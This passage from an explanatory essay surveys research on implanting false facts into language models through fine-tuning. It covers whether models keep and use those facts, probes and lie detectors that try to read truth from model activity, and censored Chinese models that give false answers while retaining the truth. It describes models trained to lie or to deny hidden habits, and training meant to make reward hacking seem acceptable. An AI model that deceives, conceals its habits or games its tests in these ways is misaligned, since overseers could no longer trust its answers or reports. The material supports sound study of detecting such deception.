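The researchers compared the documents with two other methods. One was a persuasive instruction in the prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written for each fact. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to a different answer. AlphaEdit handles only short claims, so they split each description into single sentences.

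Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a story without producing a coherent whole. Models used a false fact in their work whether it came from a prompt or from training documents, but only those trained on the documents usually maintained it when challenged. Even their belief was fragile when the fact was blatantly false. Models that had learned the false facts only from English documents gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

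A model might say 450°F only because it is playing along. To test this, the researchers created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model that had only been told to pretend the false fact was true often dropped the pretence. The fine-tuned model stuck to subtle errors and false past events far more often than the prompted model did. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning does more than teach a model to play a role.

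How well a fact took hold depended largely on how plausible it was to begin with. Before the training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests.

### Asking the model to find its own error

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, with 59% against. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that its training had included a falsehood and that it should answer from common sense. It replied that "according to verified information", the amendment had passed. A model that had only read the false claim in its prompt gave the true result.

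This was typical. The warning lowered belief in the implanted facts only slightly. Belief fell a little further when the model was also told that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief and that it should question even what seemed certain.

When the researchers showed a model a text containing its implanted fact and asked what was wrong with it, the model usually missed the falsehood unless it was egregious. In the Kansas case, the model raised a confused objection about a ban on abortion after six weeks and then repeated that the amendment had passed. For some facts, models did moderately better if they thought another model had written the text.

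Debate did not help much either. A second model argued against the fact over four turns, but the fine-tuned model usually held its position and often tried to persuade its opponent. However, the opponent's arguments in the published Kansas debate are weak. It objects that a margin of four points is too small to change the law so quickly, but a narrow majority can pass an amendment. It never mentions the real result. The fine-tuned model praises this "meticulous analysis" and does not change its position, but a well-informed person defending a true claim might not have changed theirs either.

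The scoring may also miss some uncertainty in the model's answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was closer to the true or the false account, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. A model that had become less certain of the false account, without returning to the true one, could therefore have looked as confident as before.

All these challenges point to the subject or show the model the false claim. To notice the error unaided, a model would have to pick it out from everything else it has learned. To test something close to this, the researchers told the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood and asked it to identify the falsehood. Models trained without the tag and the web pages sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the recent training had contained something *true*, so they were reporting what the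 training had made prominent rather than detecting an error. Models trained with the tag and the web pages could hardly ever name the subject.

A second model that didn't know the answer could often help the first model identify the subject over four turns of conversation. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also worked well, but this was because the invented documents kept describing their claims as surprising.

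### Why a model can use a law and also reject it

The model described earlier used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but marked it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Fine-tuning had probably not removed the inverse square law, which appears in a lot of ordinary text. The model could produce either law, and the request influenced which one it used. A physics problem resembles the documents that taught the false law, while a request to find errors resembles the many texts that correct bad physics.

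Some invented numbers show why this would expose an egregious error but not a plausible one. Suppose the odds in a physics problem are 9 to 1 in favour of the false law, and a request to find errors makes the truth 30 times more likely relative to the falsehood. The odds fall to 9/30 = 0.3, so the model would keep to the false law about 23% of the time. If a more plausible falsehood starts at odds of 99 to 1, the same request lowers them to 99/30 = 3.3, and the model would keep to it about 77% of the time.

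Two other results fit this explanation. When models had to choose between a full true account and a full false one, they mostly chose the true one for egregious facts, even if they had given the false answer to an open question. When the researchers also put the false claim in a fine-tuned model's prompt, belief in egregious facts fell. Stating the claim may have led the model to use the evidence against it.

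A user who asks for help with an orbit will not usually ask the model to check its law of gravity first, so the model could give a wrong answer even though it has what it needs to correct the error.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in one such model, Qwen3-32B, and asked it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as setting a number of steps or telling it to think for between five seconds and a full working day. None of these methods consistently reduced the model's belief in the false facts.

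The model changed from the view it started with in at most 10% of cases. These changes were mostly towards the truth when the false fact was egregious, and mostly towards the falsehood when it was plausible. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted facts as strongly as smaller ones, or more strongly. Belief was especially strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. The researchers also trained some models on 40,000 rewordings of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning, the method used to implant the facts, before applying it to them, but these models came to believe the facts as usual.

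These results may not hold for newer models. Qwen reasoned for at most about 1,200 word pieces, because beyond that it only repeated itself, and the leading models of late 2026 can reason for far longer. Slocum and colleagues also point out that training might teach future models to question their own beliefs, which current training seems to do little to encourage.

### Showing the model contrary evidence

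Models changed their answers much more readily when they read the truth in detail. In one task, the model appeared to search the web and received a full account that contradicted its implanted fact, and its belief in that fact fell substantially.

The control experiment casts doubt on whether this is successful correction. When a model that had not been taught the false fact received a full account supporting it, the model tended to accept it, despite having learned the true one. For most types of fact, the false account misled this untaught model about as effectively as the true account corrected the fine-tuned one. A learner that accepts whichever account it has just read has not recognised the truth, though it may end up with the right answer.

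Models relied most on evidence presented as web pages, less on statements by a user, and least on the instructions in their prompt. A user who sounded more certain had more influence.

Short objections had much less effect. When the researchers mentioned a fact that conflicted with the implanted claim, the model often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accepted both. A full alternative account worked better than a bare contradiction, as it did for people who read about the paint in the warehouse.

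Asking a chatbot to look up a reliable source is therefore more useful than asking whether it is sure. But because the chatbot is open to correction by what it reads, a propaganda site in its search results could also mislead it.

### What probes found

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes to check whether a model's internal activity represented the implanted falsehoods as true. They trained their standard probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. When they applied it to the fine-tuned models, it usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

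However, the probe gave a similar result for models that were given the false fact only in a prompt, and those models often abandoned it under pressure. So a standard probe alone can't show how deeply a model holds a belief.

A stricter test used what the researchers call an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the probe works, some signal distinguishes implanted falsehoods from true facts, whether or not those facts were implanted.

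The probe detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all of the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before. This kind of probe could not distinguish the model's representations of the most plausible falsehoods from those of real knowledge.

Such a probe may respond to the style of the invented documents rather than to the model's disbelief. The test included true implanted facts, so the probe was not merely recognising invented documents in general, but the documents about false facts may still have differed from the rest. The researchers found that the probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios, which might reflect some doubt about the claims, and partly to how ordinary a text seemed, which might not reflect doubt.

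Even if a model doesn't use the difference now, Slocum and colleagues suggest that a more capable model that knows about the method might use such signs to work out which of its facts are false.

### Learning from documents that look fake

Before the training, the researchers asked Llama how likely the documents were to be machine-written. For most subjects, it rated them as clearly machine-written, often about as clearly as documents openly identified as such. It still adopted their claims when trained on them, and afterwards it rated the documents on the subject it had been trained on as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web pages.

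Even explicit warnings had little effect. In one version, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and that somebody had added it to make models believe something false. In another, the warning also listed the false claims. Models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted most of the claims about as firmly as before, and only belief in the egregious ones fell. People seem to respond better to warnings, since specific ones reversed the effect of repetition in the illusory truth experiments.

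This is less strange given how training works, since no step requires the model to judge a document before learning from it.

Labelling did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false account was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. It had apparently learned to say 450°F as part of a role. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it.

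### False claims mixed with true ones

To implant a fact, researchers train a model on tens of thousands of documents that all agree on it. A model that learns from new web pages is more likely to be trained on a mix of true and false claims. Developers often update models by continuing their pretraining on recent text, and *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested what happens when some of that text is false.

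The researchers paired well-known facts with plausible errors, such as Marseille as the capital of France, and generated passages in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers. They used 52 facts for training, then asked the models about each in ten formats, including yes-or-no questions and sentences to complete. This table shows how often models gave the false answer they had been taught.

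| Share of training examples that were false | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% |
| 50% | over 60% in most models |
| 90–100% | 79–91% |

Larger size did little to protect models from the false examples. When half the examples were false, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, gave the false answer 63% of the time, and one with 7 billion weights gave it 66% of the time.

Churina and colleagues also measured changes that might not yet appear in the answers:

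strength of belief = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)

The difference in log probability between the correct answer and the false one is positive when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If the probabilities are 20% and 5%, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A fall from 10 to 1.39 would leave the correct answer more probable than the false one, but would make that order easier to reverse.

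The false claims made up far more of this training text than they would of a normal web crawl, so the rates don't predict how often real updates corrupt a fact. Some of the examples are also questionable. One supposedly false text describes the rubber object in hockey as a ball, but several of its passages are about street hockey, in which players often use a ball, so a model that learns "ball" from them has not necessarily learned a falsehood.

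### What happens to the model's other beliefs?

If a falsehood spreads to related beliefs, those beliefs will later seem to confirm it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post about experiments on small Llama models, tested this with a truth probe that gave each statement a probability of being true. One set of training documents contained false baking advice, such as putting frozen butter in cake batter.

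In a model with 3 billion weights, the average probability of the false baking claims rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and that of statements the claims supported rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probability of the claims rose from 0.09 to only 0.47, and that of the related statements hardly changed. Another falsehood, that the result of a calculation depends on where you are, spread to related statements in both models. So falsehoods don't always spread to related statements, and they may spread less in larger models.

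The post also reports that training on false facts made truth and falsehood harder to tell apart in general. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model's probe gave simple true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on the three sets of false documents, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Much of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar kind of text rather than the falsehoods. Training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, a larger drop than the baking documents caused, while training on two sets of ordinary conversations left it unchanged.

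Other work has found that training can affect behaviour beyond the topics trained on. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) examined training on false answers as a way to make models forget sensitive information. The models then invented more false statements in unrelated tasks, perhaps because they had learned a general habit of making up plausible answers. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views changed less on subjects further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

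An implanted view can also fail to have the intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Learning to do this can lead a model to misbehave more widely. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The view concerned what is acceptable rather than a plain fact, so the result doesn't contradict the cake experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that a belief implanted this way will affect everything related to it.

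### When the answer and the decision come apart

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) shows that a model's answer to a question about a fact can be a poor guide to what the model does with that fact. Yet a developer checking whether a model has absorbed a falsehood will probably ask the model about it.

Researchers trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 sentences per false fact, and trained control models on the true versions. They then gave the models a list of eight cities and asked seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital of France was among a certain four of them. Using only the model's answers, a fixed rule picked the city that matched them best. The rule could tolerate one wrong answer.

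In direct comparisons, the falsely trained models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers did. Most of their decisions in the game therefore did not reflect the false fact, although a direct question would have suggested that they had completely replaced Paris with Berlin.

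Some of the gap comes from the game, because its rule corrects occasional mistakes and small models are bad at questions about groups of cities. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for controls. The training sentences were also much less varied than the cake documents, which may be why the false fact did not carry over well to a new task.

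A correct answer can also mislead a developer. After 500 sentences per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But its preference in those cases, averaged per word piece, had been about 98 million to 1 and was now only 1.16 to 1. The same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various offences, and charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1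 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check that looked for the number would have missed the other eight.

In a further test, they varied the number and the wording separately. Posts containing the phrase "arrests for arson" led the model to give the false story in 58 to 67% of its answers, even when the posts had the correct number, 24. Posts with the false number, 183, but a correct description of the charges never did.

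### Traces that outsiders can find

Someone who compares a model with its original version can often identify an implanted fact, even if the model itself can't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that requires no knowledge of the training documents. Researchers run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, record their internal activity at the first few words of each text, and average the difference between the two models.

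For a cake model, this difference pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified it and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a method of baking cakes. They then gave results like these to another language model, the investigator, to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The investigator identified the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for one that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many exchanges. It got most of the details right for 30%, compared with 1%.

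The traces seem to arise because the documents are so similar. If every page is about cakes, the model can predict the pages better by always treating cakes as a likely topic. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text greatly weakened the traces, and larger amounts mostly removed them. In one small model, mixing in ordinary text also weakened the implanted belief.

The method shows what subject the model was trained on but not whether the claims were true, and it requires a copy of the model from before the training. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces, so the method would probably not detect a falsehood scattered through a large and varied body of text.

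### Can more training undo it?

Further training on other text did not correct the false facts in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. After training on text that left out the affected countries, one set of models gave the false capital in reply to 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true statements corrected the models' answers but did not always correct their decisions. In one experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons. But in a game that involved choosing a city, they picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Control models that had never learned the falsehoods picked it 88.4% of the time after the same extra training.

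The corrected models led to the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the old falsehood does not explain these decisions. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. Learning one set of capitals and then another seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question.

It is unclear how general this damage is. The result comes from three runs of one model, in which false sentences had replaced the true ones and the capitals had been swapped in a cycle, so that each country received another's. Models trained on both the true and the false sentences still chose correctly in 82.7% of games after correction. In two other model families, the extra training harmed even the controls.

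Experiments on forgetting also suggest that retraining does not fully undo earlier training. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) made models forget between 10 and 50% of a body of knowledge and then taught it to them again. The models improved but did not fully recover, especially if they had forgotten a lot.

The old knowledge sometimes returns without any training on the subject. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one logical clause from networks that had learned several. Later training on unrelated clauses could bring it back, and the weights moved largely in the reverse direction of the erasure. With the capitals, by contrast, unrelated training made the false answers more common. Neither study tested a fact implanted through tens of thousands of varied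 documents, which may be harder to remove than one implanted by repeating a single sentence. A developer who tries to remove such a fact should test the corrected model on tasks that depend on it as well as on questions about it.

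## Can a model trained to say false things still tell what is true?

A model that wrongly gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes may have learned this from its training documents and use it in all its work. But developers can also train a model to give a false answer while leaving its knowledge of the subject mostly intact. Such a model resembles the Estonian pupils who could recite the official history without believing it.

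If a model states that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989, that answer alone can't show whether it ever learned the truth. It may have been trained only on texts that made this claim, or it may have been trained on accurate accounts in pretraining before later training made the denial the most probable reply. To tell these cases apart, researchers look for signs of the truth in the model's other answers, its judgements of written claims, or its internal activity. The difference matters for anyone who wants to correct the model, because it needs to be taught the truth only if it never learned it.

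### How often do censored models answer falsely?

Casademunt and colleagues tested two censored models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had another model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, including the Dalai Lama and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept 100 of the questions it answered least accurately, capping the number from each topic. They used 10 to develop their methods and the other 90 for the test.

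The researchers also needed a list of true facts to compare the answers with. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answered each question 20 times. They split its answers into single facts, dropped any that appeared fewer than three times, and had a different model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the list included candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters put up in the square.

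Each censored model then answered every question ten times. The larger model contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its answers and the smaller one in 45.4%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The censored models refused outright less often, in 6.4% and 17.6% of answers. Letting them reason before answering made almost no difference. These rates don't show how often the models mislead people about Chinese politics in general, because the researchers picked questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly. The comparison also favours GPT-4.1 mini, because the reference facts came from its own answers.

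The false answers were mixed with true ones. For 68.8% of the reference facts, the larger model stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it over its ten attempts. A model that knew nothing about the protests might guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it would be unlikely to guess the name of a statue, so the occasional correct answers are good evidence that the larger model had kept the knowledge.

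The smaller model stated only 26.5% of the facts correctly in this sense, so it might have known less. But the figure rose to 73.2% when the researchers trained it further on examples of honesty. These examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

Several other methods also drew out more true answers, including from three much larger Chinese models, but none removed all the false ones. The most effective method for DeepSeek-R1 reduced the share of answers that contradicted a fact from 37.6% to 5.6%. Some methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since even training one of the Qwen models on ordinary conversations made its answers more truthful.

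### Can a censored model spot its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also showed the censored models their own answers and asked whether they were accurate. In one version, they presented the answer as another model's. In the other, they asked the model whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. They compared the models' judgements in both versions with GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts and with a linear probe of the censored model's activity.

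| Method | Larger model: untruthful answers caught | Larger model: truthful answers wrongly flagged | Smaller model: untruthful answers caught | Smaller model: truthful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Censored model judges "another model's" answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Censored model judges its last reply | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
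| Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful answers a judge catches and the share of truthful answers it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. When the answer seemed to come from another model, the larger censored model scored 86.3%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 91.8%. The smaller censored model scored 83.2% against GPT-4.1 mini's 96.3%, a wider gap, mainly because it rejected more of the truthful answers.

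A model that produces a falsehood can usually identify it as false. A model with a plausible implanted fact mostly cannot, as with the one that gave the wrong result of the Kansas referendum. Whether a model can identify its own falsehood is therefore a useful test of whether it has learned the falsehood or only learned to say it. The test is not conclusive, because models also recognised implanted facts as false when they were blatantly so.

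The censored models may have judged some answers partly by their tone. An answer that praises the government's constant care for minorities sounds like an official statement, so a judge could mark it down without knowing the facts. The researchers also left out ambiguous answers and classed vague answers as untruthful if they omitted most of the facts.

The smaller model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked about its last reply, it reported inaccuracies more often if the reply was truthful than if it was untruthful. A user who asks a chatbot "Was that true?" may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who presents the same text as someone else's.

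### Reading the truth from internal activity

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth inside models without depending on the models' answers. They didn't tell their probe which statements were true, but relied on the logical rule that the answer to a question can't be both yes and no.

They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity. A probe turned the two recordings into probabilities, p₁ that "Yes" is correct and p₂ that "No" is. The researchers then adjusted the probe to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

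penalty = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could avoid any penalty by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term gives that answer a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

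On ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method missed a good deal. Many of the questions, such as whether a film review was positive, were not about learned facts.

The researchers then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were largely unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed about the same, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This was early evidence, from one model, that a probe can find the correct answer in a model's activity even when the model gives a wrong one.

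Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements instead. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. To check that their classifier had not just learned the facts of one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. Asking one of the models directly, with a few worked examples, gave only about 54%.

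Azaria and Mitchell's explanations for why a model writes false statements don't involve deceit, although their paper's title suggests it. A model writes one word at a time and can't take words back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few ways to finish the sentence truthfully. The probability of a true statement may also be split among many wordings, so that each is less probable than a single false one. Finally, the program often picks words partly at random.

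Later work also found little sign of deceit. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where a probe and a model's answer disagreed. If a model internally represented the truth but gave a false answer, the probe should be confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. This was common in only one of three sets of questions, and there the probe also made many mistakes. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Combining the two was often most accurate. On science questions, one model's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%, so the answers must have contained some information that the probe missed.

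### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

Unlike these researchers, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of 12 kinds of question, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high, so the model accepted 24 + 31 = 65 and rejected 55.

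The researchers trained probes only on prompts containing Alice's name, then applied them to prompts containing Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would have repeated the model's errors, but probes in the middle layers usually gave the true answer.

To measure this, the researchers used a score for how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, with 1 for always and 0.5 for guessing. They then calculated

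share recovered = (probe's score − score for Bob's answers) / (score for Alice's answers − score for Bob's answers).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. On the hard questions, the average scores were about 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's, so its probe scored roughly 0.79. Burns and colleagues' method did worse in this test, recovering 54%, or only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples without labels.

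Mallen and colleagues could also detect that something was wrong without knowing the right answer. They recorded a probe's usual pattern of scores across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts with an unusual pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

These results show that a model can keep the true answer available while giving a false one. But the training helped preserve the model's knowledge of the true answers, because it still had to give Alice correct answers. A censored model may have no such practice on the topics it avoids, and it could gradually lose knowledge it never uses.

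### What else could a probe be tracking?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both early methods on a model with about 30 billion weights. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier got 82.6% of scientific statements right. It did worse than guessing on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", getting 40.8% right. Adding the original statements and negated ones about companies to its training raised this to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

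Burns and colleagues' method scored 50% to 57%, no better than chance. In two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Each pair contained a sentence and its negation, and a probe received almost no penalty if it gave one a nearly 100% probability of being true and the other nearly 0%, whichever was actually true. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average difference between the two versions, but that did not work here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even when the subtraction works, the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

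Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say. A probe might pass every test by tracking whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. Checking that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 can't rule this out, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

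A probe that tracks common belief is an especially serious problem for detecting false teaching, because it would mark as true the popular falsehoods that a learner would want it to catch. In 1950, for example, researchers would have labelled "Humans have 48 chromosomes" as true, and such a probe would have done the same.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. A probe could similarly extract a truth that the model doesn't use when it answers. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text, and they think experiments will have to settle whether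 models do so.

### How well do the objections hold up?

The failure on negated statements may depend partly on which layers researchers probe. Levinstein and Herrmann used only layers near the end of the model, whereas the probes that handled negation in the study by Poulis and colleagues used the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues also got their most reliable results from middle layers.

The wording of the statements doesn't explain the probes' successes either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a program that tried to separate true from false statements using only the words and short phrases in them, and on most sets of statements it did little better than guessing. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the program scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while probes of two large models scored 0.97. Varied training examples evidently matter,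 though, because probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 and 0.55 on "smaller than" statements.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a model may have a general representation of truth even when a probe fails on new material, because the researchers may not have found it. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, in which a model says something false to please the user. But when the researchers trained on all the kinds at once, they found a direction that worked across them.

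Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested their objection to probes that allow only two answers. In the 2026 version of their paper, they gave 16 models statements about places, medicines and word meanings, including some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The usual probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false. They also read only the last word or punctuation mark, although the evidence may appear earlier in the sentence.

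Their own probe, which uses the whole sentence and can return "neither", carries over to new subjects but makes many more errors on them. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the probe trained on cities scored 0.96 on cities, but only 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word meanings. Training it on word meanings, a more varied subject, gave 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines.

Their experiments with shifting a model's activity along a probe's direction are relevant to the uncle problem. Shifting along their own probe's direction affected the correct word differently from a random one in 41 of 48 combinations of model and subject, compared with 24 for a simple older probe. The figure for another older probe was 40, even though it did poorly on new subjects, so a direction can affect a model's answers without being a reliable guide to truth. All the statements were simple and the models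 had at most about 15 billion weights, so the results may not extend to complicated claims or today's largest models.

### When training teaches the lie

Detectors that work on a model told to lie can fail on one trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared the two. To study trained lies, the researchers made 13 models with hidden habits. One type avoided requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes. These models mentioned the habit in their written reasoning but denied it when asked.

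The detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on models told to lie. Two probes and a method based on answers to unrelated questions fell to between 50% and 65% on the trained models. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still scored 82%, but the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed their habits. The probe in Casademunt and colleagues' study did better on censored models, at 71.3% and 82.7%, perhaps because false claims about public events are easier to detect than a model's denials about itself.

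That probe may have detected that a model had been told to deceive, rather than that a statement was false. The researchers trained it on pairs of identical statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, telling the model to be accurate for one and inaccurate for the other, so the two differed only in the instruction. This would still help explain the probe's success on censored answers, but that success would be weaker evidence that the models represent those particular claims as false.

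A falsehood detector can also miss deception that contains no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models could reliably mislead without saying anything false. Censored models may do the same when they leave out the central facts about an event, as the wartime poster left out the towns its own side had bombed.

All these methods need test cases where researchers know whether the model was being honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have enough. If a model has been trained to say that Berlin is the capital of France and a probe detects no lie, the probe may have failed, or the model may no longer represent Paris as the capital. Censored models are useful test cases because they sometimes give the true answer, which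 is evidence of what they know. A more thoroughly trained model might never do so, which would make it much harder to tell whether it was hiding the truth or no longer knew it.

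## Can a learner correct its teachers by reasoning and testing?

Joe Hin Tjio had learned, like other biologists of his generation, that humans have 48 chromosomes. He corrected his teachers by using a weak salt solution to swell the cells and spread the chromosomes apart, which let him see them clearly enough to count 46. Tjio and Levan's 1956 paper also mentions colleagues who kept finding 46 in human liver cells and had put the work aside because they couldn't find the other two they had been taught to expect.

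A learner can also recalculate from the teacher's own figures, prove a result from premises she already has, or find a record the teacher never controlled. These methods work because the teacher's wishes can't change the result. Reasoning for longer is often not enough. The models that reasoned for longer about their implanted facts had no new evidence, and mostly kept those facts.

### Soviet biology under Lysenko

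In the 1930s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won the support of Soviet leaders by promising better crops within a few years, much sooner than plant breeders thought possible. He denied that genes exist. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. The government then dismissed geneticists from the universities and withdrew their textbooks.

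Students now learned that heredity is a property of the whole organism, and that plants and animals pass on changes caused by their surroundings. Lysenko also taught that wheat could turn into rye. His followers called genetics a reactionary Western doctrine, which gave students a reason to distrust any foreign book that defended it.

But some of the evidence came from Lysenko's own side. Gregor Mendel's theory predicts that in certain crosses three quarters of the offspring will show the dominant form of a trait. In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva, a follower of Lysenko, published counts of pea plants in which many families missed this ratio. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov replied in 1940 that they ought to miss it. In a family of n plants, the number with the dominant form varies by chance around 3n/4, with a standard deviation of

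√(n × 3/4 × 1/4).

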